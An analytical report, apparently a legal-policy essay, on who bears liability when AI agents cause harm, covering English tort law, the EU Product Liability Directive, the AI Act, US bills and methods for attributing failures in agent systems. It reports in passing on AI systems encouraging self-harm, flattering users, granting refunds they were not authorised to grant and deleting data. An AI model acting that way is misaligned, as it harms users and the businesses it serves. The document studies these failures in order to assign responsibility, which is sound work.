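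The decision does not bind other courts, but the taskforce expects English law to reach a similar result. According to A&O Shearman, a court is likely to treat a chatbot's statements as those of the business if the business presents the chatbot as speaking with its authority. The developer of the model or application is unlikely to count as making the statements. Someone in Moffatt's position would therefore have a good claim against the business but usually not against the model provider.

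Disclaimers may help a company that clearly labels answers as AI-generated and unreviewed. They should help the electricity supplier less, because it tells its customers to settle refunds with the agent and so can't reasonably object when they rely on the agent's decisions.

### Should the general-purpose developer be spared?

The taskforce is lenient towards foundation model developers largely because it is hard to foresee what people will do with a general model. But a provider can foresee how the model will behave without knowing which product will use it. If tests show that a model encourages despairing users to harm themselves, some despairing user will probably encounter that behaviour, whether through a toy, a companion app or an electricity company's helpline.

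English law does not require a defendant to foresee exactly how an injury will happen. In Hughes v Lord Advocate (1963), Post Office workers left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The House of Lords held that he could recover damages because a burn from a lamp was foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. A model provider could similarly foresee self-harm without foreseeing the talking bear. In the United States, the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, has drafted a template bill that would treat developers of the most advanced models as manufacturers, unless somebody else had substantially altered the model.

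The counterargument is that foreseeability alone does not create a duty. A&O Shearman note that English courts are very reluctant to recognise duties to an indeterminate class of people, and a popular model may reach hundreds of millions of people. The integrator knows whether its users are children and can add filters or decide not to launch. The Technology & Marketing Law Blog also warns that strict liability could lead model makers to sell only their own finished products instead of letting other companies build on their models.

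The taskforce compares a developer that knows people may misuse its model to a knife maker that knows some knives will be used in crimes. It accepts that a developer could be liable for creating a "source of danger" without suitable safeguards, but expects such cases to be rare. A&O Shearman doubt the comparison, because misuse of a model could do far more serious and widespread damage. The comparison also concerns people who set out to do harm, which does not describe a teenager whom a model encourages towards suicide.

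The reply is convincing for losses that depend on the product, such as the improper refunds, because the provider knew nothing about the refund policy. It is much weaker for losses caused by a tendency that the provider measured or should have measured before release. Since the April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which confirmed users' doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, a large provider can hardly claim that such behaviour is unforeseeable.

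A duty of reasonable care would require the provider to test for dangers that a competent developer knows about, reduce those it can and tell integrators about the rest. It would not make the provider liable for everything its model does. If a provider disclosed that its model becomes less reliable in long conversations about suicide, and a toymaker ignored the warning, the provider would have a good defence to a negligence claim. If the provider had withheld that finding, it would be hard to justify excusing it from liability just because it didn't know about the toy.

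## Duties and liability fixed by statute

Courts settle liability questions one case at a time, but a legislature can settle some of them in advance. The EU's new Product Liability Directive sets out who must compensate an injured person, while its AI Act gives each company duties that regulators enforce with penalties. A company can still be liable under the Directive even if it complies with the AI Act, and breaching the Act does not automatically mean that it owes anyone compensation.

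### Software as a product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive. Both make manufacturers strictly liable for defective products. The new rules apply to products that go on the market or into service after 8 December 2026, a date changed from 9 December by a correction in May 2026. The 1985 rules still govern older products.

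Under the European Union's Directive, software now counts as a product however the customer gets it. The recitals, the explanatory notes at the start of the Directive, expressly include software that runs in the cloud and treat the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. A hosted agent will therefore be a product in Germany, although it probably isn't one in the UK.

Information is still not a product under the new directive. In a 2021 case under the old directive, an Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on aching joints for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice suffered a skin reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A company whose chatbot gives bad medical advice may cite that case, but the comparison looks weak because an AI system generates the advice, whereas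 the newspaper only carried it. The new directive's recitals also make a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour liable when the product's behaviour causes harm.

A product is defective if it is less safe than the law requires or than the public is entitled to expect. Fitness for purpose is a separate question, since an AI agent that refuses every refund is useless but not unsafe. Courts must consider foreseeable misuse and the needs of the intended users. A warning cannot make a defective product safe, so a talking toy bear that tells children how to light matches would still be defective with a warning on its box.

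The Directive takes effect through national laws, which member states must pass by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished passing theirs. Twelve states had draft laws, with Germany, Slovakia and the Netherlands furthest ahead, and seven had taken first steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress. An injured person generally can't enforce a directive against a private company, so claimants in a state that misses the deadline will have to rely on older national law, which judges must read in line with the Directive as far as the wording of that law allows.

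### Component makers and recourse

Under Article 8, the manufacturer of a finished product is liable for harm from a defective component that it built in or allowed somebody else to connect. The component's maker is also liable if that component made the whole product defective. A component can be intangible and can be a digital service that the product needs in order to work, so a hosted model seems to qualify. The definition of a component also includes raw materials, so a model provider would probably fail if it argued that a model is just an ingredient and that the recitals name only providers of AI systems as manufacturers.

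The component maker has its own defence if it proves that the product's defect came from the product's design or from the product manufacturer's instructions. If a toymaker puts an ordinary model in a bear without filters, the model provider can blame the bear's design. If the toymaker orders a custom model that never contradicts a child, the provider can blame the order. The provider has to prove the defence, so once a claimant has shown that the model was defective, doubts about who was to blame for the bear's behaviour count against the provider. Unlike the American component-part rule, the Directive has no separate provision for a supplier who provides a sound component but helps to build a defective product.

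Makers of free and open-source software are exempt if they supply it outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds a product on such software is still liable for it. It is less clear how courts will treat a company that gives away a model's weights and earns its money by hosting the same model.

If several companies are liable for the same harm, the injured person can recover the full amount from any of them. National law then determines how much the company that paid can recover from the others. None of them can use a contract to limit what it owes the injured person, and national law can't cap that amount either.

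To encourage innovation by small firms, Article 12 of the Directive lets a manufacturer agree by contract not to seek recourse against a software company with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets. The Directive does not mention similar agreements with large companies. The better reading is probably that national law decides whether these are valid, because the Directive's ban on liability limits protects only the injured person. If so, a large model provider's liability cap still limits what an integrator can recover from it through recourse. An integrator could argue, however, that allowing the waiver for small firms implies a ban for everyone else.

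### Control after the sale

A manufacturer can usually escape liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. It cannot do so if the defect came from software, an update, a connected digital service or the lack of a safety update, and the cause was within its control. A manufacturer has control if it can supply updates or consents to someone else supplying them. The recitals give the example of a smart television advertised with a video app the buyer has to download from another company. If the app later becomes defective, the television's maker is liable alongside the app's maker. An integrator whose product depends on a model that the provider updates is in much the same position as the television's maker.

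The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce predicts that English law may impose a duty on companies that have sent out updates. The Directive does not oblige anyone to update a product. But if a manufacturer is able to update a dangerous product and doesn't, it cannot argue in its defence that the product was safe when sold, even if it has never sent an update.

Manufacturers have another defence if nobody could have discovered the defect while the product was under their control. The test is the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, and what the company knew is irrelevant. A provider could hardly use this defence for flattery, because OpenAI described it publicly in 2025, but the defence might succeed for a failure that no researcher had yet seen. States may remove the defence. Finland has long done without it and plans to continue, according to Reed Smith.

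Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, is liable as its manufacturer. Product safety rules may define what is substantial. If they don't, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and must increase the danger or create a new one. The modifier can avoid liability by proving that the defect was in a part the modification did not affect.

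This rule is hard to apply to fine-tuning. A provider that sells fine-tuning as a service has consented to changes in its model, so those changes seem to remain within its control. But a provider whose terms forbid medical uses can argue much more convincingly that an integrator's medical fine-tuning was outside its control.

An injured person has three years to sue after learning of the harm, the defect and who is responsible. The right to claim generally expires ten years after the product went on sale, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period because the law treats the result as a new product. For the same reason, a product launched in 2025 could probably come under the new rules if a new model substantially modified it in 2027.

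### Losses that the Directive leaves out

Only individuals can claim under the Directive, which covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. It excludes damage to the defective product itself, to property used only for work, and to data used even partly for work. Purely financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy are not grounds for a claim by themselves, though other laws may cover them.

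Most of the losses in the earlier examples would therefore fall outside it. The electricity supplier could not claim its £250,000 in improper refunds, because it is a company and the loss is purely financial. PocketOS could not claim for its deleted booking data. Jake Moffatt, though an individual, could not claim because he lost only money. A freelance photographer whose laptop an agent ruined could claim for the laptop if she also used it privately, but not for her clients' pictures.

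A business can claim indirectly if it takes over an injured person's rights. A health insurer that has paid for a patient's treatment can do this where national law or its contract allows.

### The home medical assistant

Suppose a Lithuanian integrator launches a home medical assistant in January 2027, built on an American company's hosted model. A clinic gives it to patients with heart conditions. One patient dislikes the bruises from her blood thinner and keeps telling the assistant that she wants to stop taking it. The assistant first advises her to call the clinic, but eventually agrees. She stops taking the drug and has a stroke, which costs her €200,000 in care and lost earnings.

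She can sue the integrator as the assistant's manufacturer, and the model provider if the model was defective. The provider will reply that it sold a general-purpose model and that the assistant's design was at fault, because a sensible integrator would have blocked any advice to stop a prescribed drug. This reply is strong if the provider had warned integrators that the model changes its answers when users push back, but weaker if it had advertised the model for medical use. Since the provider is outside the EU, she can arguably also sue the EU representative that the AI Act requires foreign model providers to appoint.

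If the clinic counts as a distributor of the assistant, it is liable under the Directive only if no responsible company in the EU can be identified and the clinic fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of her request. She could still sue the clinic for medical negligence under national law. The clinic would become a manufacturer if it put its own name on the assistant or switched on a dosing feature that the integrator had disabled for safety.

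The integrator has few defences. It can't blame the provider's March update, because it had agreed to receive the provider's updates. The damages it owes also aren't reduced because the provider was at fault too. A court could reduce them if the patient had been careless, but a manufacturer should expect patients to argue with a medical assistant.

| What went wrong | Who is liable to the patient under the Directive | Who should finally bear the loss |
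|---|---|---|
| The model gives in to pressure, and the integrator added no safeguard | The integrator, and the provider unless it proves its defence | Both, in shares that national law and their contract determine |
| The model was sound, but the integrator told it never to contradict a patient | The integrator | The integrator |
| The clinic switched on the dosing feature without permission | The clinic, and the integrator if the assistant was already defective | Mostly the clinic |

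Recourse is most complicated in the first case. Suppose national law would put 70 per cent of the €200,000 loss on the provider and 30 per cent on the integrator, and the provider's terms cap its liability to the integrator at €40,000. If the patient collects from the integrator, the cap reduces what the integrator can recover from the provider from €140,000 to €40,000, so the integrator bears €160,000. If she collects from the provider instead, the cap does not affect her claim. The provider pays €200,000, recovers €60,000 from the integrator and bears €140,000.

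The provider's final bill therefore depends on whom the patient chooses to sue. Patients have reason to sue a large provider because it can pay. If they do and the integrator is bankrupt, the provider bears the whole €200,000. If the integrator is solvent, an uncapped indemnity like the one in OpenAI's 2025 agreement could let the provider recover the whole sum from the integrator. An integrator selling in Europe should negotiate that clause before the cap.

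### What the AI Act makes model providers disclose

The AI Act places duties on companies before any harm occurs. Under the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), "provider" covers both a company that supplies a model and one that supplies a finished AI system under its own name. The integrator of the medical assistant is therefore the system's provider, and the clinic is its deployer.

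Under Article 53, the provider of a general-purpose model must give documentation to companies that intend to build on it. The documentation has to give them a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do, and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. An annex lists the minimum contents, including:

- the tasks the model is meant for and the kinds of system it can go into
- the acceptable-use policy, licence and release date
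- the technical means needed to integrate the model
- the formats and maximum size of its inputs and outputs
- the type and origin of its training data

The annex does not require providers to disclose failure rates or safety test results. An integrator that wants to know how often a model gives in to insistent patients must rely on the provider's broader duty to explain the model's limitations, and the provider can respond with a general statement that the model makes mistakes. The Act also lets providers protect trade secrets. Open-source models are exempt from this disclosure duty unless they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

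These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026).

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. A design on the market before its date will be covered only after a significant change, though systems meant for public authorities have a separate 2030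 deadline. A medical assistant launched in January 2027 could therefore remain exempt from these rules for years, although medical-device law would still apply and replacing the assistant's model might well count as a significant change.

### Taking over a provider's duties

Article 25 of the Act moves the duties of a high-risk system's provider to another company if that company puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a European electricity supplier might buy a general customer-service agent and then use it to judge which customers are creditworthy enough for a payment plan. Credit scoring is a high-risk use, so the supplier would have to meet the provider's duties on risk management, testing and record-keeping. It might not realise this, because it had changed only a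 few lines of instructions.

The original provider must then cooperate with the new one by supplying information and reasonable technical access. It can avoid this duty if it has clearly stated beforehand that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. This exemption seems fair to a company that built a chatbot to answer questions about opening hours, but it also gives every cautious provider a reason to include such a prohibition in its terms.

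The integrator of the medical assistant sells its own system under its own name, so it is a provider even without Article 25. The article matters to it mainly because the provider of a high-risk system and its component suppliers must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider will receive so that it can comply with the Act. Makers of open-source tools are exempt from this requirement, unless the tool is a general-purpose model.

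The 2026 amendments introduced fines for breaching the duty to cooperate or the duty to make this agreement. The maximum is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies. This gives an integrator some leverage over a provider that refuses to disclose anything beyond its standard documents. But the agreement only has to cover information and help, so it can leave every liability cap and indemnity unchanged. For medical devices and similar products, the Commission can relax these duties where existing safety laws protect people equally well.

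An integrator that fine-tunes a model could also become a model provider. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, this happens if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the computing power used for the original model. If the integrator can't find out that figure, the limit is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. An integrator that exceeds the limit has to document only its own changes.

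Few integrators will come close to a third of 10²⁵ operations. A common estimate of the operations needed for training is six times the number of parameters (the model's weights) times the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the data. Fine-tuning a model with 100 billion parameters on a million conversations of 1,000 tokens each therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly 5,500 times less than the threshold. Computing power is convenient for regulators to use, but it is a poor measure of danger, because a little fine-tuning was enough to misalign the small model in the experiments on diluted training data.

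Supervision also depends on whether one corporate group makes both the model and the system. If so, the Commission's AI Office generally supervises both, with exceptions for some regulated sectors. If an independent integrator builds the system, a national authority usually supervises the integrator while the Commission supervises the model provider. The two regulators will then need to share information about any failure that arises from the combination of model and system.

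### Why a breach is not automatically liability

The AI Act gives an injured patient no right to compensation. Fines that the AI Office imposes on providers of AI systems go into the EU's budget. A breach may also be unrelated to the injury. For example, if the model provider failed to state its model's release date, it broke Article 53, but the omission did not cause the patient's stroke.

Even when a breach caused the loss, courts ask what harm the rule was meant to prevent. In Gorris v Scott (1874), a shipowner ignored an order to carry sheep in pens, and a storm washed the sheep overboard. Pens would have saved them, but the English court rejected their owner's claim because the order was meant to stop disease from spreading. German law similarly allows a claim for breach of a statute only if the statute was meant to protect people like the claimant. A patient injured by medical AI could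 probably rely on a rule that requires safety testing, but not on one about summarising copyrighted training data.

A breach can still help a claimant indirectly, because under the Product Liability Directive, breaking a mandatory safety rule can lead a court to presume that the product was defective. Obeying the rules is a defence for the manufacturer only if the legal requirement itself caused the defect.

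In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have made it easier to prove that a careless company's AI had caused harm, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a European Parliament debate in October 2026 in which Socialist and Green members asked for new liability rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared harmful AI to a phone charger that explodes at home. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook.

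The EU's Product Liability Directive already treats an AI system that injures someone much as it treats a charger that explodes. The Directive excludes other harms, such as discrimination and purely financial loss, and the AI Act does not fill this gap because it does not provide compensation. Any case for another liability law therefore has to rest on these excluded harms.

### American statutes

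California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It therefore covers model providers, integrators and clients. Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements would fail under this statute.

California's AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm on its own, but it does not make anyone liable. Defendants can still argue that their conduct did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that another company was at fault. If a Californian patient sued over a medical assistant, the model provider could not argue that the model had acted on its own, but it could argue that the integrator had removed a safeguard.

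In 2024, Colorado passed a law regulating AI used in important decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. The legislature has since postponed and revised it. The original version required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Developers had to tell deployers about a system's limits and training data, and deployers had to assess its effects and notify the people concerned. A company that substantially modified a system counted as a developer. Only the state's attorney general could enforce the law, so a rejected job applicant could not use it to sue the developer or deployer.

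Two bills introduced in the US Senate in 2025 would have opposite effects on liability. The AI LEAD Act, from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers in federal court over defective designs and inadequate warnings. Deployers would be liable in the same way if they substantially modified a system or deliberately misused it. The bill would also restrict contract terms that unreasonably limit a developer's liability, which could affect the liability caps in model providers' standard terms.

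Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would instead protect AI developers when a doctor, lawyer or other professional uses their product to serve a client. To qualify, a developer would have to publish documentation of how its model works and where it fails. The professional would remain responsible for using the product properly. The protection would suit a tool that a cardiologist consults before changing a prescription, but it would be a poor fit for the home medical assistant, which patients use without a professional.

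## Proving which party's part failed

Most of the divisions of liability described so far depend on knowing whose part failed. For example, if the electricity supplier specified the model, its integrator may not be liable for the model's weaknesses but will still be liable for its own instructions. The payment records don't show whether the model or the instructions let a customer talk the agent into a refund. If somebody has kept the right evidence, engineers can often find out by experiment. Mills & Reeve report that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce expects expert witnesses to work this way, reviewing the prompts and generating different scenarios to test how the AI reached its output.

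### What to keep

No single company holds all the information an investigator needs to know exactly what the agent received and did. That information includes the agent's instructions, the results its tools returned, the exact model version and whatever the safeguards let through.

| Evidence | Who usually holds it | How it gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Refund policy, payments and permissions | Client | Staff change a setting without recording the date |
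| Instructions, tool code and safeguards | Integrator | New versions overwrite old ones |
| Full text sent to the model | Integrator, and the provider for a limited time | Nobody logs it, or the storage period ends |
| The model itself and the provider's own tests | Provider | The provider retires the model |

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, measured how much incomplete records hinder tracing a failure to its source. They collected 220 failed runs of AI agent systems, and experts marked the component and step responsible for each failure. An AI investigator given full records and the correct answer to each task identified the right component 66 per cent of the time and the right step 30 per cent of the time. Without the agents' inputs and the description of the system, those figures fell to 54 and 17 per cent. A client that keeps only the customer's messages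 and the agent's replies lacks roughly the same information.

### Running the case again

The investigator next restores the agent to the moment before the improper refund and lets it continue. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that reading a transcript can't replace this step, because a reader can't distinguish what caused a failure from what merely accompanied it.

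One replay proves very little, because the model's replies vary. Suppose the agent grants the refund in 30 of 100 replays, but in only 5 of 100 when the investigator restores last month's instructions. The effect of the old instructions is the difference, 25 refunds in 100. They did not cause all 95 refusals, since the agent refused 70 times without them. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) builds this comparison into its tests of AI investigators by comparing each corrected run with a placebo, in which the agent repeats its original action from the same point.

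Replays can also agree with one another but differ from the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools sometimes failed at random, and restored each state five times. The five restored runs always matched each other, but they differed from the original in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. The saved states had left out the position of the random-number generator, and the differences disappeared once the researchers saved that too. They used a fixed script in place of a model and the final results never changed, so the practical damage is uncertain. An expert should still compare replays with the original log before relying on them.

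Exact replay may be impossible with a hosted model. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, explains that a hosted model's answers can vary with how the provider's computers group requests, even at the setting meant to remove randomness. A model running locally, one request at a time and with a fixed random seed, repeated its answers exactly. Experts examining a hosted model therefore have to compare failure rates over many runs.

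### Changing one part at a time

To find the source of the failure, the investigator changes the model, the instructions, the tools and the safeguards one at a time and measures the failure rate after each change. But the result of a single swap can mislead. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran several models inside four harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its work. On a set of 45 programming tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash succeeded 36 per cent of the time and MiniMax M3 31 per cent inside the harness Codex CLI. Inside OpenCode, DeepSeek succeeded 32 per cent of the time and MiniMax 63 per cent. An expert who tested in only one harness would have drawn the wrong general conclusion about which model was weaker.

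If several parts changed before the failure, the investigator should test every combination of old and new versions. There are four combinations for two changes and eight for three.

Changing a safeguard can show that the integrator could have prevented the loss, which may be enough to prove carelessness, but it doesn't show that the model was sound. For example, a £200 limit on the refund tool would stop the improper refunds whether the model or the instructions had caused them.

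### Two harmless changes and a bad combination

Suppose the integrator rewrites the refund agent's instructions to make it more sympathetic, and the provider brings in a new model at about the same time. Tests give these rates of improper refunds per 20,000 conversations:

| | Original instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1 | 1 |
| New model | 1 | 10 |

In 200,000 conversations, about ten weeks of traffic, the agent grants 100 improper refunds instead of 10. The extra 90 cost the electricity supplier £180,000.

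Courts usually start by asking whether the loss would have happened but for the defendant's act. The 90 extra refunds would not have happened without both the new model and the new instructions. Each change is therefore a cause of all 90, and adding the two together gives 180 refunds when only 90 occurred. Each company can also truthfully say that its own change did no harm when tested alone.

Shah uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory, for the similar problem of dividing blame among an agent's steps. The method averages the effect of each change over every order in which the changes could have happened. If the instructions change first, they add no refunds and the new model then adds 90. If the model changes first, it adds none and the instructions then add 90. Each change therefore averages 45. If the new model alone had failed 4 times in 20,000, the method would have attributed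 60 of the extra refunds to the model and 30 to the instructions.

Small tests can't support such fine divisions. In a test of 20,000 conversations, a combination that averages 1 failure per 20,000 produces five or more only about 0.4 per cent of the time, and one that averages 10 produces fewer than five about 3 per cent of the time, so the test separates those two well. But a combination that averages 4 would also produce fewer than five about 63 per cent of the time, and the investigator could easily mistake it for a harmless one. Staged arguments make larger tests practical here too, since 2,000 of them provide about as much evidence as 200,000 ordinary conversations.

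### When the original model is gone

If the provider has retired the original model, nobody can run the tests in the top row of the table. In the bottom row, the rate is 1 with the original instructions and 10 with the new ones, so the new instructions look like the whole cause. The integrator can no longer run the one test that would show its instructions were harmless until the model changed.

Records from live use help if the agent ran for some weeks with the new instructions on the original model. Otherwise, the integrator should test the old and new instructions on both the original and replacement models before the original is shut down. This is feasible with 60 days' notice if the integrator already suspects a problem. It could also ask the provider to promise access to a retired version for testing during a dispute. In England, a company that expects to be party to a lawsuit must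 preserve relevant documents, but a provider may not know that the supplier and the integrator are in dispute. An integrator that uses an open-weight model can keep a copy.

### Three ways to divide the £180,000

The tests show that both changes mattered, but not who should pay. In one version of events, the provider gives 60 days' notice and the integrator moves the agent to the new model without testing it. In another, the integrator has tested its new instructions on the original model, and the provider then redirects the integrator's requests to the new model overnight.

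| Basis | Integrator moves without testing | Provider redirects overnight |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | £90,000 each | £90,000 each |
| Control | Mostly the integrator | Mostly the provider |
| Fault | The integrator | The provider, if it was careless or broke a promise; otherwise nobody, and the supplier keeps the loss |

Equal shares are easy to apply and happen to match the Shapley result, but they treat a company that could have tested the combination like one that never had the chance. Fault is the fairest basis when one side was clearly careless, but it is the most expensive to prove, and there may be no fault to find. Control seems the best general rule for a contract, because dated records of changes will usually show who created the combination and who could have tested it first. Equal shares are a sensible fallback if both parts changed on the same day or the records are missing.

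Legal theory hasn't settled the matter either. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, proposes tracing the human decisions behind an AI system, from the goal of its training to its deployment and use, and grading each party's responsibility by how specific its intentions were and how foreseeable the harm was. These criteria are useful to a court, but they don't determine each party's percentage of the liability, and Hilbert lists "who owes what share" among the remaining gaps.

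### AI investigators

Investigators increasingly use AI to find where a run went wrong, because nobody can read a million conversations. The methods have improved quickly. On failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents, the best automated method tested in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) identified the right agent 53.5 per cent of the time and the right step 14.2 per cent of the time, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026). A later method from 2025 reached 36.2 per cent for the step. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) checks whether each agent correctly used the information it received, which helps distinguish an agent that misread a reliable source from one that passed on an earlier mistake. It averaged 66.8 per cent for the agent and 57.6 per cent for the step across five sets of failures.

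Some of those sets contain mistakes that researchers planted, which can be easier to find. On one set of natural failures, BLADE identified the right step only 31 per cent of the time. A civil court asks what is more likely than not, so an expert could hardly rely on that result alone. When Chen and colleagues let their investigator check its findings by re-running the system, its accuracy on steps rose slightly, from 30 to 33 per cent.

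Canale and Soulis test whether an investigator can rescue a failed run, instead of relying on expert labels. The investigator may replace one action, and the original agent then continues alone. On 62 repeatable failures in a simulated retailer's back office, the best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51 percentage points more than the placebo did. There were five failures that no model could repair. However, the action whose replacement rescues a run may not be the one that first went wrong.

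The definition of the responsible step can decide who gets the blame. Suppose the model agrees to an improper refund and a checking agent, which the integrator added, fails to stop it. Chen and colleagues would blame the checker, because the failure was still recoverable until then. Guo and colleagues would blame the model, because they look for the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues more broadly that a failure can have several valid explanations. These studies also assign blame to agents and steps, not to companies, and every agent in a product may run on the same provider's model. Their methods are best used to choose where to begin the replays.

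### When "but for" blames nobody

Under the usual test of causation, everyone can escape blame, just as everyone can be blamed. Suppose the provider, the integrator and the supplier each make a careless change, and any two of these changes are enough to injure a patient. Each company can then say that the injury would have happened without its change, because the other two would still have caused it.

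English law addresses this problem through the principle of material contribution. According to Mishcon de Reya, it applies when several careless parties together caused one harm, but no single party's carelessness was necessary or sufficient to cause it. The claimant then only has to show that a party's breach probably made a material contribution to the harm. Courts have mostly used the principle in industrial disease and medical negligence cases, but the taskforce sees "no reason in principle" why they could not apply it to AI.

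*New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) describes the taskforce's example of two waste plants, one run by people and the other by an AI system, that negligently release equal amounts of waste into a river and together push the pollution over a threshold. As described, the example may not need a special rule. If neither plant's waste would have crossed the threshold alone, each plant is already a "but for" cause, like the two changes to the refund agent.

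Mills & Reeve distinguish a second exception, from the Fairchild case, in which science could not identify which exposure to asbestos had caused a cancer. The House of Lords held that it was enough for a defendant's breach to have materially increased the risk. The taskforce thinks this exception could extend to AI. The argument looks weaker for AI, because no experiment could have identified the responsible exposure in Fairchild, whereas investigators can often test an AI product if the companies have preserved it. The argument would be stronger against a company that had let the evidence be lost.

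Both exceptions require a breach of duty, so they mainly help people with physical injuries. The supplier could seldom use them against the provider, because the provider usually owes the supplier no duty to prevent purely financial loss.

### Disclosure and presumptions in the EU

The EU's Product Liability Directive gives injured people more help with getting evidence. The patient who had a stroke after a home medical assistant agreed that she could stop taking her blood thinner would first have to show enough to make her claim plausible. The court would then have to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, limited to what is necessary and proportionate and with protection for trade secrets. The court could also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form, which matters if the evidence is a million lines of logs.

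The court must presume that the assistant was defective in any of three situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence.
- The assistant broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the harm.

If the assistant was defective and the harm is typical of that defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the harm. A stroke is a typical result of stopping a blood thinner. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the patient need only show that a defect, or its link to her stroke, is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

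These rules determine whether a company must compensate the patient, but not how the companies divide that compensation between them. An integrator that has paid her still has to prove what the model contributed to her injury. The Directive's disclosure rules were written for injured people's claims, so the integrator should secure a right to the provider's evidence in its contract.

### Should bad behaviour be enough?

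In a negligence claim, an American claimant normally has to show what the developer did carelessly. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) proposes that a model's egregious misbehaviour should itself count as evidence of carelessness. If a chatbot encouraged a user to commit suicide, the claimant could put the case to a jury without further proof of carelessness, and the jury could find for the claimant but would not have to. Ramakrishnan suggests two possible tests: whether the behaviour would be a serious crime or intentional wrong if a person did it, and whether it violated a clear expectation of safety. An improper refund would probably fail both.

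The proposal extends an old rule about accidents that ordinarily happen only through negligence. It also responds to a shortage of independent experts. Many people who understand frontier models have worked for the companies that make them and may still own shares in them, and outside testers depend on those companies for access.

The main objection is that it would weaken the search for facts. A claimant who must prove carelessness has to demand the developer's test results and internal warnings, and everyone can learn from what is disclosed, but a claimant who needs only a transcript has less reason to look. The developer would have some reason to produce evidence of its own care, but it could also settle early and reveal nothing. That loss still seems worth accepting for behaviour this serious, because a claimant who can't find an expert may otherwise never get the facts into court.

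The rule also presumes that the developer was careless even when the integrator may have caused the behaviour, perhaps by telling the model never to contradict a user. A developer should be able to rebut this presumption with substitution tests showing that the model behaves safely under ordinary instructions.

### Collecting from one and sharing among all

Under English law, if a claimant proves that several companies wrongfully caused one indivisible injury, each company is liable for the whole, so the claimant doesn't have to prove their shares and can collect from whichever can pay. That company can then seek a contribution under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 from anyone else liable for the same damage, normally within two years of the judgment or settlement. The court sets a just and equitable share based on how far each company's conduct caused the harm and how blameworthy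 it was.

This right is less useful to the integrator of the refund agent. The provider is usually not liable to the electricity supplier, so the integrator usually cannot claim a contribution from the provider and has to rely on its own contract with it.

Joint liability also determines who covers the share of a company that can't pay. Suppose an English court holds a provider, an integrator and a clinic responsible for 50, 30 and 20 per cent of a patient's £200,000 loss, and the integrator is insolvent and uninsured. The patient can still recover the full £200,000 from the other two. If they split the integrator's £60,000 in proportion to their own shares, the provider pays about £143,000 in total and the clinic about £57,000. Many American states restrict joint liability, so each defendant pays only its own share of some or all losses. Under that rule, the patient bears the £60,000.

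Construction professionals often seek the same result by contract. A net contribution clause limits a firm's liability to its fair share of the loss, on the assumption that everyone else responsible pays theirs. In West v Ian Finlay & Associates (2014), the Court of Appeal upheld such a clause in an architect's contract with two homeowners. Their builder had become insolvent, so the homeowners bore the builder's share.

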